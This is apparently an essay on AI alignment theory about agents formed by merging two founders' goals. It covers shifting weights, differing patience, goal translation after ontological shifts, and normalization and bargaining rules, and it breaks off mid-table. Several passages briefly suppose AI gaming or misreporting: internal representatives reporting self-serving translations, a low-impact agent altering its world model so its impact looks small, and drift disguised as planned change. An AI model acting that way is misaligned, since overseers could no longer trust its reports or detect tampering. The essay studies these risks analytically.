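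Demski found this strange. The usual reason to bet by the Kelly formula is that the gambler's utility rises with the logarithm of money, and founders don't value weight that way. In the cake example, raising Alice's weight from 40% to 60% makes no difference to her, while raising it from 60% to 70% gets her the whole cake. Demski reasoned that a selfish founder would care only about bets that could carry it across such a threshold. The formula doesn't take thresholds into account, so he suggested that the founders are betting for the good of the group.

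A reader replied in the comments that self-interest is enough. If half a cake were worth more than 20, Alice and Bob would each still prefer the bet until that value reached 27, which is what the bet is worth to them. The robot with 90-10 weights also switches from giving away the whole cake to cutting it at exactly 27. So in this example, the changing weights lead to the bet exactly when both founders would have chosen it for themselves. On this view, the 10% weight that Bob keeps after losing reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a case he thought very unlikely, rather than compensating him for the loss.

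The reply is right about founders who bargain over the whole policy at once. But that isn't necessarily a reason for a founder to accept changing weights in place of fixed ones at the same starting number, because what she can expect to get also depends on how the weights will change. If Alice had bargained for a fixed weight of 70%, she would get the whole cake whatever its colour, worth 30 to her. If the robot instead starts her at 70% and changes the weights by the rule, a green cake lowers her weight to about 21%, Bob gets the cake, and her expected value drops to 27. To keep what she had, she would need a starting weight above 18/19, or about 95%.

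Cautious founders might want the weights to move less. Gamblers often stake only part of the amount the Kelly formula gives, and if Alice staked half that amount, she would finish with 70 chips after a red cake instead of 90. According to a comment in the same discussion, the first round of betting takes place at the right odds, but the weights then move too little, which makes later decisions worse.

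The bet benefits both sides only in expectation, and only if the loser lets it stand. Critch and Russell attach the second condition to contracts of this kind.

### Founders who differ in patience

Economists usually describe patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of a result for each period it has to wait. Suppose A and B now value the same product equally, but A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.5. The merged agent gives them equal weights.

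| Choice | Score of the 10 | Score of the 13 | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now, or 13 in period 1 | 10 | 13 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.10 | 10 |
| 10 in period 2, or 13 in period 3 | 10 × (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 5.30 | 13 × (0.729 + 0.125)/2 = 5.55 | 13 |

At the founding, the agent plans to wait for the 13 in period 3. In period 2, it can take 10 now or 13 next period. If it starts again from equal weights, its choice is the one in the top row of the table, and it takes the 10. Neither founder acting alone would reverse its plan this way.

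Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2015) that the problem is general. If a group's members have different discount factors, any smooth way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity makes the group either time-inconsistent or a dictatorship, in which one member's preferences decide everything. Respecting unanimity means that if every member prefers one plan, so does the group. Time consistency, as they define it, requires that the group's ranking of two plans not depend on when the plans begin or on what happens in periods where the plans are identical.

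It may seem that the founders could simply agree on a discount factor in between, such as 0.7. The proof rests on the fact that this makes the agent reject plans that all its founders want. Consider a plan that adds 48 units now, takes away 140 in the next period and adds 100 in the one after:

- A values it at 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 3.
- B values it at 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 3.
- An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 values it at 48 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −1.

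B likes the plan because some units come immediately, and A likes it because others come last. Jackson and Yariv showed how to build such a plan for any discount factor between A's and B's, so a consistent group must use one member's exact discount factor.

With fixed weights, the inconsistency always takes the form of present bias, in which the group is impatient about the near future and increasingly patient about more distant choices. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a result t periods away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting and have often used it to describe individuals.

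If the factions voted instead, they could keep reversing their decisions. Suppose three founders have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and they vote on whether to keep the present plan or adopt one of two changes. The first would change payoffs over the next three periods by +1, −6 and +6, and the second by +2, −6 and +3. Two of the three founders prefer the first change to the present plan, two prefer the second change to the first, and two prefer the present plan to the second change. Whichever option they choose, a majority will prefer another.

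To see whether people who decide for others show the same bias, Jackson and Yariv ran an experiment with 60 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each subject made choices that set the payments of three other people. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, because real waiting would have brought in the subjects' own patience. Each recipient's discount factor set how much money a later token was worth. In one pair of choices, subjects picked between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, then between 105 in the second period and 160 in the third. For recipients with factors of 0.2 and 0.9, the early tokens pay more in total in the first choice and the later tokens pay more in the second. More than a third of the subjects switched in this way. Over all the choices, 75% of the subjects were present-biased, and only one was time-consistent by Jackson and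 Yariv's definition. Just under a third acted as if they were adding up the payments, while the rest also tried to avoid inequality. The result shows that the bias comes naturally to people dividing small sums of money, but an AI designer could choose not to copy it.

### Counting from the founding date

Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency may ask for too much. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separated three properties:

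- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today is still the best one to follow tomorrow.
- *Stationarity*: at any given date, putting off two options by the same delay doesn't change which one is better.
- *Time invariance*: the agent ranks future options in the same way whatever the date is when it ranks them.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition combines stationarity and time invariance. The table with 10 and 13 shows that a group that takes account of both A and B can't be stationary, so it has to give up either time invariance or time consistency. If it gives up time invariance, it can still keep to its plans.

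The merged agent does this by always evaluating from the founding date. Millner and Heal proved that a weighted sum of discounted utilities is time-consistent exactly when each founder's weight after t periods is proportional to its starting weight times its discount factor to the power t. For A and B that means 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ against 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ:

| Periods since the founding | A's weight (discount factor 0.9) | B's weight (discount factor 0.5) |
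|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

In period 2, the agent compares 10 now with 13 next period, using weights of 76% and 24%. The 13 is worth about 10.5 now, so the agent waits, as it had planned.

The same behaviour can also be described with constant weights. Each founder's weight applies to that founder's total discounted utility since the founding, including periods that have already passed. The agent can't alter the past, so only the future part affects what it does, and in that part the discount factors have already reduced B's stake. Whether the weights changed therefore depends partly on which description one uses, much as it did with the cake.

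*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016), the working paper behind the article, illustrates a version of the argument with 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune from a cousin. A planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who looks only at the future sees that the sisters have equal claims but unequal money, so she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. A merged agent that resets its weights every period would treat A the way this planner treats Bertha, and A could foresee this before merging.

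Millner and Heal do think time invariance plausibly describes some groups. When a nation decides every generation how much oil to pump, the new decision-makers may feel no duty to weigh things as their grandparents did. A merger between two founders is closer to the twins example, but it would become more like the oil example if later generations of successors each brought their own view of the bargain.

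Millner and Heal also dispute what the laboratory experiment measured. Its subjects made each choice once, about fixed options, and never returned in a later period to confirm or overturn a plan. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about consistency over time. They cite a study of household spending that rejected constant weights with one shared discount rate but found considerable support for weights that shift in the way their formula requires.

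The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Jackson and Yariv wrote that groups will either need commitment devices or go back on their plans, and evaluating everything from the founding date is a commitment. Human groups find it hard to keep because someone usually wants to start counting from today. A merged agent with a fixed, dated utility function would have it built in. Even an agent carelessly built to reset its weights would have a motive to stop. At the founding, it would value its planned 13 at 5.55 and foresee its later self settling for a 10, which it would value at only 5.30, so it would prefer to rewrite itself before that happened.

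### Where the schedule leads

On this schedule, the less patient founder ends up with almost nothing. The economist Truman Bewley proved in 1982 that, in a standard model of economic growth, any Pareto-optimal plan eventually leaves only the most patient member with anything to consume. In the survey *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2021), Pakhnin called the result stunning because it holds even if the members differ by the smallest amount. A smaller difference just makes it take longer. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and equal starting weights, the weights take about 290 periods to reach 95-5, which may not be long for an agent that expects to last for millions of years.

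B may still gain from the merger. Suppose the two ore fields renew themselves every period, A and B again want paperclips and thumbtacks, and each founder adds up its own product at its own discount factor. Alone, each would make 4 billion per period. If they merge with equal weights, the agent makes 6 billion of each product in periods 0 and 1. In period 2 the ratio of the weights reaches 1.8² = 3.24, which exceeds 3:1, so from then on the agent makes 8 billion paperclips per period and no thumbtacks. Discounted to the founding date, B gets 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 billion thumbtacks, compared with 8 billion if it had stayed alone. A gets about 76 billion paperclips instead of 40 billion.

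B would prefer 6 billion thumbtacks in every period, which it values at 12, and a founder with enough bargaining power might insist on that. But both sides could still do better by trading across time. If the agent makes only thumbtacks in period 0, splits the fields as usual in periods 1 and 2, and makes only paperclips after that, B's total rises from 12 to 12.5 and A's from 60 to about 68.6. Whenever the founders differ in patience, both can do better than an even split in every period.

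### Telling a planned change from drift

All these shifts are planned weight changes, because the founders agreed at the start on the rule that produces them, but an outsider could mistake them for a takeover. In the example with renewing ore fields, the agent makes equal amounts of both products for two periods, then stops making thumbtacks, although its resources and technology have not changed. An observer who knew only that A and B had merged on equal terms might reasonably conclude that A had tampered with the goal.

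Differences in belief and patience can also cancel each other out. When founders differ in both, each one's weight is multiplied every period by its discount factor and by the probability it gave to what the agent observed. If B gave 1.8 times as much probability as A to what was observed in each period, this would exactly offset B's impatience, and the weights would stay at 50-50. An observer who saw only the constant weights could not tell that they would have moved if B had predicted less well.

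To tell planned changes in the weights from real drift, the observer would have to calculate what the weights should be now. That would require the starting weights, the discount factors, the founders' original beliefs and a full record of what the agent has observed. Without this information, real drift towards A could be mistaken for a planned change. A merged agent that wanted to prove its honesty to outsiders would have to keep a record of the founders' beliefs long after they stopped being useful to it, even the ones that turned out to be wrong.

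## What happens to the compromise when the agent's concepts change?

Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Physicists later worked out that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and they dropped the idea of caloric. People still wanted warm houses. But an AI whose utility function counted the caloric in a house would have trouble applying that function after the same discovery, because its new description of the world would contain no caloric.

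An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world, and an ontological shift replaces one ontology with another. Most learning doesn't replace the ontology. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) lists acquiring a new concept separately from revising or overturning an old one. A merged agent that learns of a third ore field only adds an object to its ontology. But if it overturns a concept that a founder's goal depends on, the goal no longer refers to anything.

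A utility function assigns values only to states in the agent's ontology. When the ontology changes, the agent believes the world is in one of a different set of states, and the function assigns no value to any of them. The argument for goal preservation then fails, because the agent can't use its current function to score the new states. The agent has to extend its goal to those states, and the old goal doesn't fully determine how.

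Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on a wiki about AI alignment, recommends, as a default, that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take X's place in the utility function. An agent that valued heat and learns that heat is disordered motion should now value disordered motion, and should still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. The essay defends this as the sensible choice, but says that an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be equally consistent and would have no wish to start caring again.

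Even the default can leave choices open. Suppose the agent had always counted the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable thing. Once it learns that they are physically different, it must decide whether both are still valuable. Or suppose it had adopted the explicit theory that caloric is what makes warmth good. It could look for the nearest thing to caloric in the new physics, perhaps electricity, or it could go back to what it valued before it adopted the theory, which Arbital calls "rewind and rescue".

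### A method for translating goals

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a systematic way to carry a utility function across. He gave the example of an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but in a quantum description atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them.

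His method has four steps:

1. Write both ontologies as models with a finite list of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with certain probabilities, and each state produces an observation. Both models use the same actions and observations, since these depend on the agent's body and not on its theories.
2. Define a map, φ, that reads each new state as a mixture of old states, such as half of one and half of another. Define a second map from the old states to the new ones.
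3. Choose the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. To test a pair, translate a new state into old terms, let the old model predict what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Repeat this in the other direction, and check the observations as well. The best maps have the smallest total mismatch.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states in its mixture:

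U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), added up over all old states o

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs was this:

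| New square | How the map reads it in old terms |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Old square 1 |
| 2 | Old square 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 50.3% old square 2, 49.6% old square 3 |
| 4 | Old square 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Old square 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. The test is tiny, though, and de Blanc acknowledged that his method is ad hoc, works only for finite models, and takes too much computation for large ones. The search also found several local optima, maps that no small adjustment could improve, so different runs could end with different translations.

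### Why a merged agent has more to lose

A clumsy translation that shrinks every value of a utility function to a fifth does no harm to an agent with a single goal. In a merged agent, shrinking only one founder's utilities this way has the same effect as cutting that founder's weight to a fifth.

De Blanc's method can narrow the range of a founder's utilities but can't widen it, because an average never lies outside the range of the values that go into it. If a founder's concept survives the shift intact, its utilities keep their full range, but if the concept fits badly, they may lose some of it. Suppose founders A and B have utilities U1 and U2, which both run from 0 to 1 and have equal weights. Action X would raise U1 by 0.5, and action Y would raise U2 by 1. After a shift, A's concept translates perfectly, but the new state closest to B's best outcome translates to a mix of 20% the old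 best and 80% the old worst. Y can now add at most 0.2 to U2, while X can still add 0.5 to U1.

| | Score of X | Score of Y | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Y |
| After the shift | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | X |

Both weights are still 0.5. The agent has not tampered with its goal or broken the agreement, but B now loses a decision it used to win. B would do worse in the example with two ore fields, where the same squeeze would turn equal weights into an effective ratio of 5:1. That is past the 3:1 limit, so B would get nothing.

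In the worst case, one founder's term in the merged goal becomes constant. *Ontology identification*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible. Its designers defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and treated atoms as basic objects because they knew nothing of nuclear physics. When the agent finds that atoms have parts, a literal reading of its goal gives every likely world the same value, because none contains basic carbon atoms. The agent then cares only about the tiny chance that it lives in some other kind of world, such as one where a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics. An agent with no other goal would behave very strangely, but a merged agent might look sensible because it would follow the other founder's goal in almost everything.

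Translation can also favour a founder by making its goal easier to satisfy. Suppose A wants the agent in de Blanc's corridor to stand at the right end and B wants it on the second square. Under the old description, which has four squares, each goal covers one square, or 25% of the corridor. Under the new description, which has five, A's goal still covers one square, but B's covers all of the second square and about half of the middle one. If the agent divided its time equally among the five squares, A would get 20% of what it wanted and B about 30%.

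Often more than one translation between the old and new concepts fits. Suppose A wants the second square of the old corridor and B wants the third, and they have agreed to count each new square as the old square it most resembles. Under de Blanc's map, the middle square of the new corridor goes to A, by 50.3% to 49.6%. But the corridors look the same from both ends, apart from the labels "left" and "right", so the mirror image of his map scores exactly as well, and under that map the middle square goes to B.

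The stakes could be much higher when the agent learns to describe and build objects atom by atom. Until then, all paperclips and thumbtacks were about the usual size, so nobody had to say how small one could be. Suppose the agent can now make either product with a quarter of the metal, and so get four times as many from each field. With equal weights and no cap on numbers, everything depends on which small objects count:

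| Small versions count as | Paperclips made (billions) | Thumbtacks made (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither product | 6 | 6 |
| Thumbtacks only | 0 | 32 |
| Paperclips only | 32 | 0 |
| Both products | 24 | 24 |

All four readings give the same answer for every paperclip and thumbtack that existed before, so past examples can't show which reading is correct. Even a rule that looks neutral, such as counting anything that still works, favours the founder whose product can shrink further. If a working thumbtack needed only a sixteenth of the usual metal while a paperclip needed a quarter, the agent would make thumbtacks in both fields.

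*Ontology identification* compares this kind of question with whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon that makes the same chemical bonds, and whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. More facts about nuclei or brains would not settle either question, because the answer is partly a decision about what to value. When a merged agent makes such a decision, it also settles a matter between its founders.

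Sometimes the shift joins two concepts instead of splitting one. Ancient Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognized that both were the planet we call Venus. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this example to argue that concepts don't have fixed boundaries. If A had wanted the morning star left alone and B had wanted the evening star mined for metal, they would have merged without noticing that their goals conflicted. If both had wanted their star preserved, the merged agent would protect Venus with the combined weight of both goals.

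### What the founders could do about it

The simplest repair is to rescale after translating. In the example with X and Y, the agent multiplies the translated U2 by five so that it runs from 0 to 1 again, and Y wins as before. Rescaling fails if a term has become constant, because there is no variation to stretch. It also fails if a term is nearly constant. If the translated U2 varies by only 0.001, and most of that variation is error in the map, rescaling gives half of the influence over the agent's choices to noise.

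Rescaling by the full range can even cause the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose both goals translate perfectly, but the new physics allows an outcome worth 5 to B, when the best used to be worth 1. If the agent rescales U2 to run from 0 to 1, Y's value falls to 0.2 and the agent ranks X above Y.

In a more careful version, the founders could list some familiar outcomes, such as a billion thumbtacks of the usual size, and require that their relative values stay the same after any shift. In the example, Y would still be worth twice as much as X. This test would also catch a translation that made a founder's term constant, because ordinary thumbtacks would then be worth no more than scrap.

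Economists make a similar assumption when they model people who become aware of possibilities they had never considered. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a key axiom in this work is that attitudes to risk stay the same as awareness grows. A merged agent that satisfied this axiom would rank gambles between the old outcomes as it did before. However, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that some of this work covers only the addition of new states and not the finer division of old ones. The discovery of isotopes or tiny thumbtacks divides an old category into several new ones, and the agent can't work out from the value of the whole category how to divide that value among them.

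The founders could instead agree on a translation rule when they merge. De Blanc imagined a similar rule for ordinary agents. The programmer would write a utility function for one ontology, and a procedure would translate it to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The merged agent would treat the founders' rule as part of its goal and protect it. A change that followed the rule would be planned rather than drift, even if it left B much worse off.

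But no one knows a general rule that works. De Blanc offered his only for small finite models, and its result depends on where the search starts, so the founders would also have to agree on a starting point and a way to break ties. The founders might also understand the agreement differently. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) discusses the formal ontologies written for databases and shared vocabularies. It argues that two people can accept the same axioms and still interpret them differently, because they understand the ordinary-language descriptions differently. Founders could likewise sign the same formula with different ideas of what "thumbtack" means, and the difference might not matter until long after both had shut down.

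Another option is to keep a representative of each founder inside the merged agent and let it translate its own side's term. If each representative has a fixed share of the votes, a founder no longer loses influence when its utility scale is squeezed. But each representative would have a reason to report whichever translation led the agent to make the most of what its founder wants, even if that translation was wrong. Bob had the same kind of incentive to misreport his beliefs about the cake. The representatives would also have to update their own concepts, so each would face a smaller version of the original problem.

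Leaving the choice of translation to the merged agent might not be safer. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews proposals for AIs that change the world as little as possible. It raises a related worry, that an agent which measures its impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to change the model until its impact looks small. A merged agent could similarly favour the translation that made its compromise easiest to satisfy.

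Finally, the founders could define their goals by pointing at something instead of describing it. They could define U2 by "whatever B would have meant by a thumbtack if it had known the new physics", or store some sample thumbtacks and refer to those. For diamonds, *ontology identification* considers looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or having the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure. The page adds that the same problem can then arise with the programmers, since an agent that thinks of them as made of carbon atoms may not be able to find them once it models the world as quantum fields.

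After a merger, B may no longer exist to be asked what it meant. The merged agent could keep a copy of B to consult, but the copy, like a representative, would have an incentive to give whichever answer yields the most, unless it had to answer before learning what each would yield. "What B would have meant" can also have several answers. Arbital lists several rules for working out what someone would want with better knowledge. One keeps the person's explicit theories where they can be kept without much strain, and another relies on the intuitions behind those theories. Each rule is consistent by its own standards, so the founders would have to choose between them at the start.

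Fixing the trade-offs between familiar outcomes seems the most useful of these remedies, because the founders can understand what they are agreeing to. It protects B from losing out by accident, but it doesn't settle whether a tiny thumbtack counts. To settle that, the founders need either a definition with explicit limits or a trusted way to ask what was meant.

### How serious is the problem likely to be?

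The problem would be small if capable agents tend to arrive at the same concepts and keep them, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, some ways of summarizing the world are useful to almost any mind because they reflect how the world is arranged rather than how the mind works.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of this for certain concepts. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Take two chunks of gas in the same container, some distance apart. Temperature has two properties:

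- *Redundancy*: measuring either chunk alone is enough to find the temperature.
- *Mediation*: once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk tells you nothing more about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a concept with both properties a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chunks, and Bob's concepts, whatever they are, fully explain why the chunks are related. Then Alice can always work out the temperature from Bob's concepts, because both chunks carry information about the temperature and Bob's concepts account for everything the chunks have in common. Conversely, a concept of Alice's is certain to translate only if she could read it off either chunk alone, since Bob might use the complete detailed state of one chunk as his concept. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

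Alice can stand for the merged agent before its concepts shift, and Bob for the same agent afterwards. Temperature is a natural latent, so if A's goal depends only on temperature, the agent can still compute U1 from its new concepts, with the same range. If B's goal also depends only on natural latents, neither founder loses anything when the goals are translated into the new concepts. Founders worried about such shifts could try to define their goals in terms of natural latents.

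The theorem requires natural latents, which don't always exist. It also requires the old and new models to agree about the observations in question, but an agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted something badly. Wentworth and Lorell answer that a concept is safe wherever the old theory predicted correctly. The old theory's predictions are probably correct for temperature in a warm house, but this is less certain in the conditions a very advanced agent might create.

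Some evidence suggests that concepts converge. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. *Representing Beauty* (2025) collects such findings, including evidence that networks trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they improve, and that they resemble the human brain in some respects.

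Most of these networks learned from data that humans produced or selected, so their agreement may partly reflect that data. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) cites a hypothesis by Genewein and colleagues that AI systems trained on human concepts can't discover new ones from raw data. If that is right, agreement among present systems is only weak evidence about agents that can. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that trained networks seldom separate concepts perfectly in their representations in realistic settings, although earlier theoretical work predicted that they would.

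An agent that pursues long-term goals will probably have to refine its concepts many times. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, for a class of simplified environments, that an agent can achieve goals requiring more steps only if it has learned a more accurate model of its environment. This gives some support to both sides. Accurate models of the same environment should make similar predictions, but a merged agent that plans for thousands of years would need a far more detailed model than its founders had when they wrote down their goals.

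An agent's concepts could shift even without new physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of from not knowing where to find them in the agent's model. The second problem could arise much earlier, if the agent finds a more efficient way to represent the things it already knows about.

How much trouble a change of concepts causes depends on how the agent stores its goals. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a forum post, argues that a utility function need not assign numbers to complete physical descriptions of the universe. A function that did would become undefined with any change in fundamental physics. An agent could instead attach values directly to statements such as "there are a billion thumbtacks". Those values would survive a change of physics, and the agent would only have to learn how the statements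 relate to its new description of the world.

That helps only if "thumbtack" itself stays the same. In practice, an agent may well use the same concepts for its beliefs and its goals, although the standard picture of a rational agent keeps the two separate so that one can change without the other. If the agent learns a better concept of a thumbtack in order to predict thumbtacks, its goals may shift slightly at the same moment. The informal model *agents as webs of beliefs* goes further and treats beliefs, goals and actions as three aspects of one thing. A merged agent like this might have no separate formula to translate, and so no point at which a rule or a representative could intervene. Its goals would change gradually as it learned. Dai's single check at construction would also be harder, because the founders couldn't find a line of code containing U1 and U2 with their weights.

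For founders who want ordinary physical things, the case for convergence seems fairly strong for typical examples. Almost any advanced agent could probably still recognize a standard thumbtack in a new ontology. But the merged agent looks for whatever scores highest per tonne of ore, which will often be something at the edge of the concept, like a thumbtack with a sixteenth of the metal. Two agents could therefore agree about every thumbtack people have ever made and still disagree about nearly everything the merged agent produces.

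## Does a fixed weight still give a fair share when resources grow?

Even if a merged agent never changed its concepts, formula or weights, one founder's share could shrink to almost nothing as the agent came to own more. Suppose founders A and B divide R units of a resource, and both get nothing if they don't agree. A values every unit equally, so its utility from x units is x. B has diminishing returns, and its utility from the remaining y units is ln(1 + y).

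At the founding, R is 2. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the founders' gains:

(2 − y) × ln(1 + y)

The product is highest when B gets about 0.855 units, or 43% of the total. A merged agent stops moving units between A and B when one more unit would add the same amount on each side. One more unit always adds w1 for A, and it adds w2/(1 + y) for B. The agent therefore chooses this split when w2 is 1.855 times w1, which gives weights of about 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B.

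Now R grows to 100 and the weights stay the same. R doesn't appear in the condition w1 = w2/(1 + y), so B still gets 0.855 units. That is less than 1% of the total, and A gets the rest. If the founders bargained again over 100 units, the Nash solution would give B about 23.

In effect, the fixed weights give B the first 0.855 units and A everything after that. This protects B if resources shrink. If the total were 0.8 units, B would get all of it and A nothing. A lender and a shareholder divide a company's income in a similar way, because the lender collects first and the shareholder keeps any growth.

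### Putting the founders on a common scale

A's 0.35 and B's 0.65 don't show which founder matters more, because the two utility functions have no common unit until the founders choose a normalization. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several such rules. Two of them are:

- *Range normalization* shifts and stretches each utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1.
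- *Variance normalization* stretches each function until its values are equally spread out. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the rule divides each function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, so theories take the place of founders. They want equally credible theories to have an "equal say", and they reject range normalization because it depends only on each theory's two extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory that only forbids certain acts, including lying. After range normalization, one lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. The second theory therefore wins, and Sophie may not lie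 to a murderer at her door to save her family. In a merger, a founder with a pass-or-fail goal would gain the same kind of advantage over a founder whose goal can be met to many degrees.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance, but someone who worked with them on the problem writes in a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that the search for a principled scale "in a certain sense" failed.

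Both rules have a further drawback for founders who expect to grow, because they depend on which outcomes are possible. When R is 2, A's utility can run from 0 to 2 and B's from 0 to 1.10. With equal weights on the range-normalized functions, the agent gives B 0.82 units. When R is 100, the ranges are 100 and 4.62, and the agent gives B 20.7 units. A's range has grown fiftyfold and B's only about fourfold, so each unit of A's utility now counts for much less.

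Variance normalization also needs a probability for each outcome. If every split is equally likely, the standard deviation of A's utility rises from 0.58 to 28.9 as R grows from 2 at the founding to 100 later, and B's rises from 0.31 to 0.89. B then gets 0.88 units when R is 2 and 31.6 when R is 100. The two rules give B almost the same amount when R is 2, but differ by 11 units when R is 100.

So "equal weights on a common scale" doesn't determine the split until the founders also say when the agent should measure the scale. If it measures only once, at the founding, the weights stay fixed, and B gets less than 1% of 100 units as before. If it measures again after every change, it can reverse its preference between two outcomes that were available all along. Under range normalization with a limit of 2 units, giving each founder one unit scores 1.13 and giving both units to B scores 1. When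 the limit rises to 100 units, the same two outcomes score 0.16 and 0.24, so the agent now prefers to give both units to B.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proved that rescaling within each decision can also lead to cycles, where the agent picks the first of three options over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. They recommend a scale based on all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighted by its starting probabilities. Those probabilities never change, so the scale stays fixed as the agent learns. If A and B had thought at the founding that R was equally likely to stay at 2 or rise to 100, the expected ranges would be 51 and 2.86. With equal weights on that scale, B would get both units if R stayed at 2, and 16.9 units if it rose.

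### Scale first or outcome first?

Two writers on a related problem disagree about whether a scale should determine the compromise. They consider agents in distant parts of the universe that can't communicate but reason alike. Each agent might help the others' goals, expecting the others to do the same. Like the founders, these agents must decide which weighted sum to maximize.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) calls dropping the weights and adding up the utilities "passing the buck", since the choice of scale then determines how much each party's goals count. He objects to range normalization because some parties would have no reason to accept the result. For example, if a beggar and a millionaire give their goals equal weight, half of the millionaire's resources go to the beggar's goals and the millionaire gets little in return.

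The example with two ore fields shows the same thing. Suppose A owns seven eighths of each field and B owns one eighth. Alone, A makes 7 billion paperclips and B makes 1 billion thumbtacks. The maximum for each product is 8 billion, so range normalization treats the founders equally, and the merged agent makes 6 billion of each. A loses a billion paperclips by merging, although another deal, such as 7.2 billion paperclips and 2.4 billion thumbtacks, would have helped both.

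Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give every party the same expected gain compared with not compromising. He admits that this also compares utilities between parties, but a mistake in the comparison would do less harm, because everyone would still gain something. He also calls variance normalization a promising line of research.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues that variance normalization can fail too. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to provide 3 to player 2, who has nothing useful to offer in return. Their utilities have the same variance, so maximizing the normalized sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice, which leaves it worse off than with no deal. This case is easy to avoid in practice, since player 1 could not gain from any deal and would never propose a merger. But the unequal ore fields show that a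 scale can also spoil a merger that could benefit both sides.

Treutlein would therefore derive the weights from a bargained outcome, preferably the Nash solution. The difference from Oesterheld is smaller than it seems, because the Nash solution also implies a scale. Its weights make the two agents' weighted gains equal. In the example with 2 units, A's gain times its weight is 0.35 × 1.145 = 0.40, and B's is 0.65 × 0.618 = 0.40.

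His method protects the founders from a deal that is bad when they sign it, but not from one that becomes bad as resources grow, since it also produced the weights of 0.35 and 0.65.

### Bargaining rules when new options appear

The founders could instead tell the merged agent to repeat the bargaining calculation whenever its options change. They would then have to choose a bargaining rule, and Nash's has two well-known alternatives.

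*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could make if the other got only its disagreement utility. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) studies rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as 1:1 or 2:1, and make those gains as large as the options allow.

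The rules differ in the ore-field example. A and B again own half of each field, so the disagreement point is (4, 4), and all the rules start from (6, 6), using a 1:1 ratio for Kalai's. Then the new process makes it possible to turn the South's ore into 8 billion paperclips instead of 2 billion.

| Rule | Paperclips (billions) | Thumbtacks (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed | 14 | 0 |
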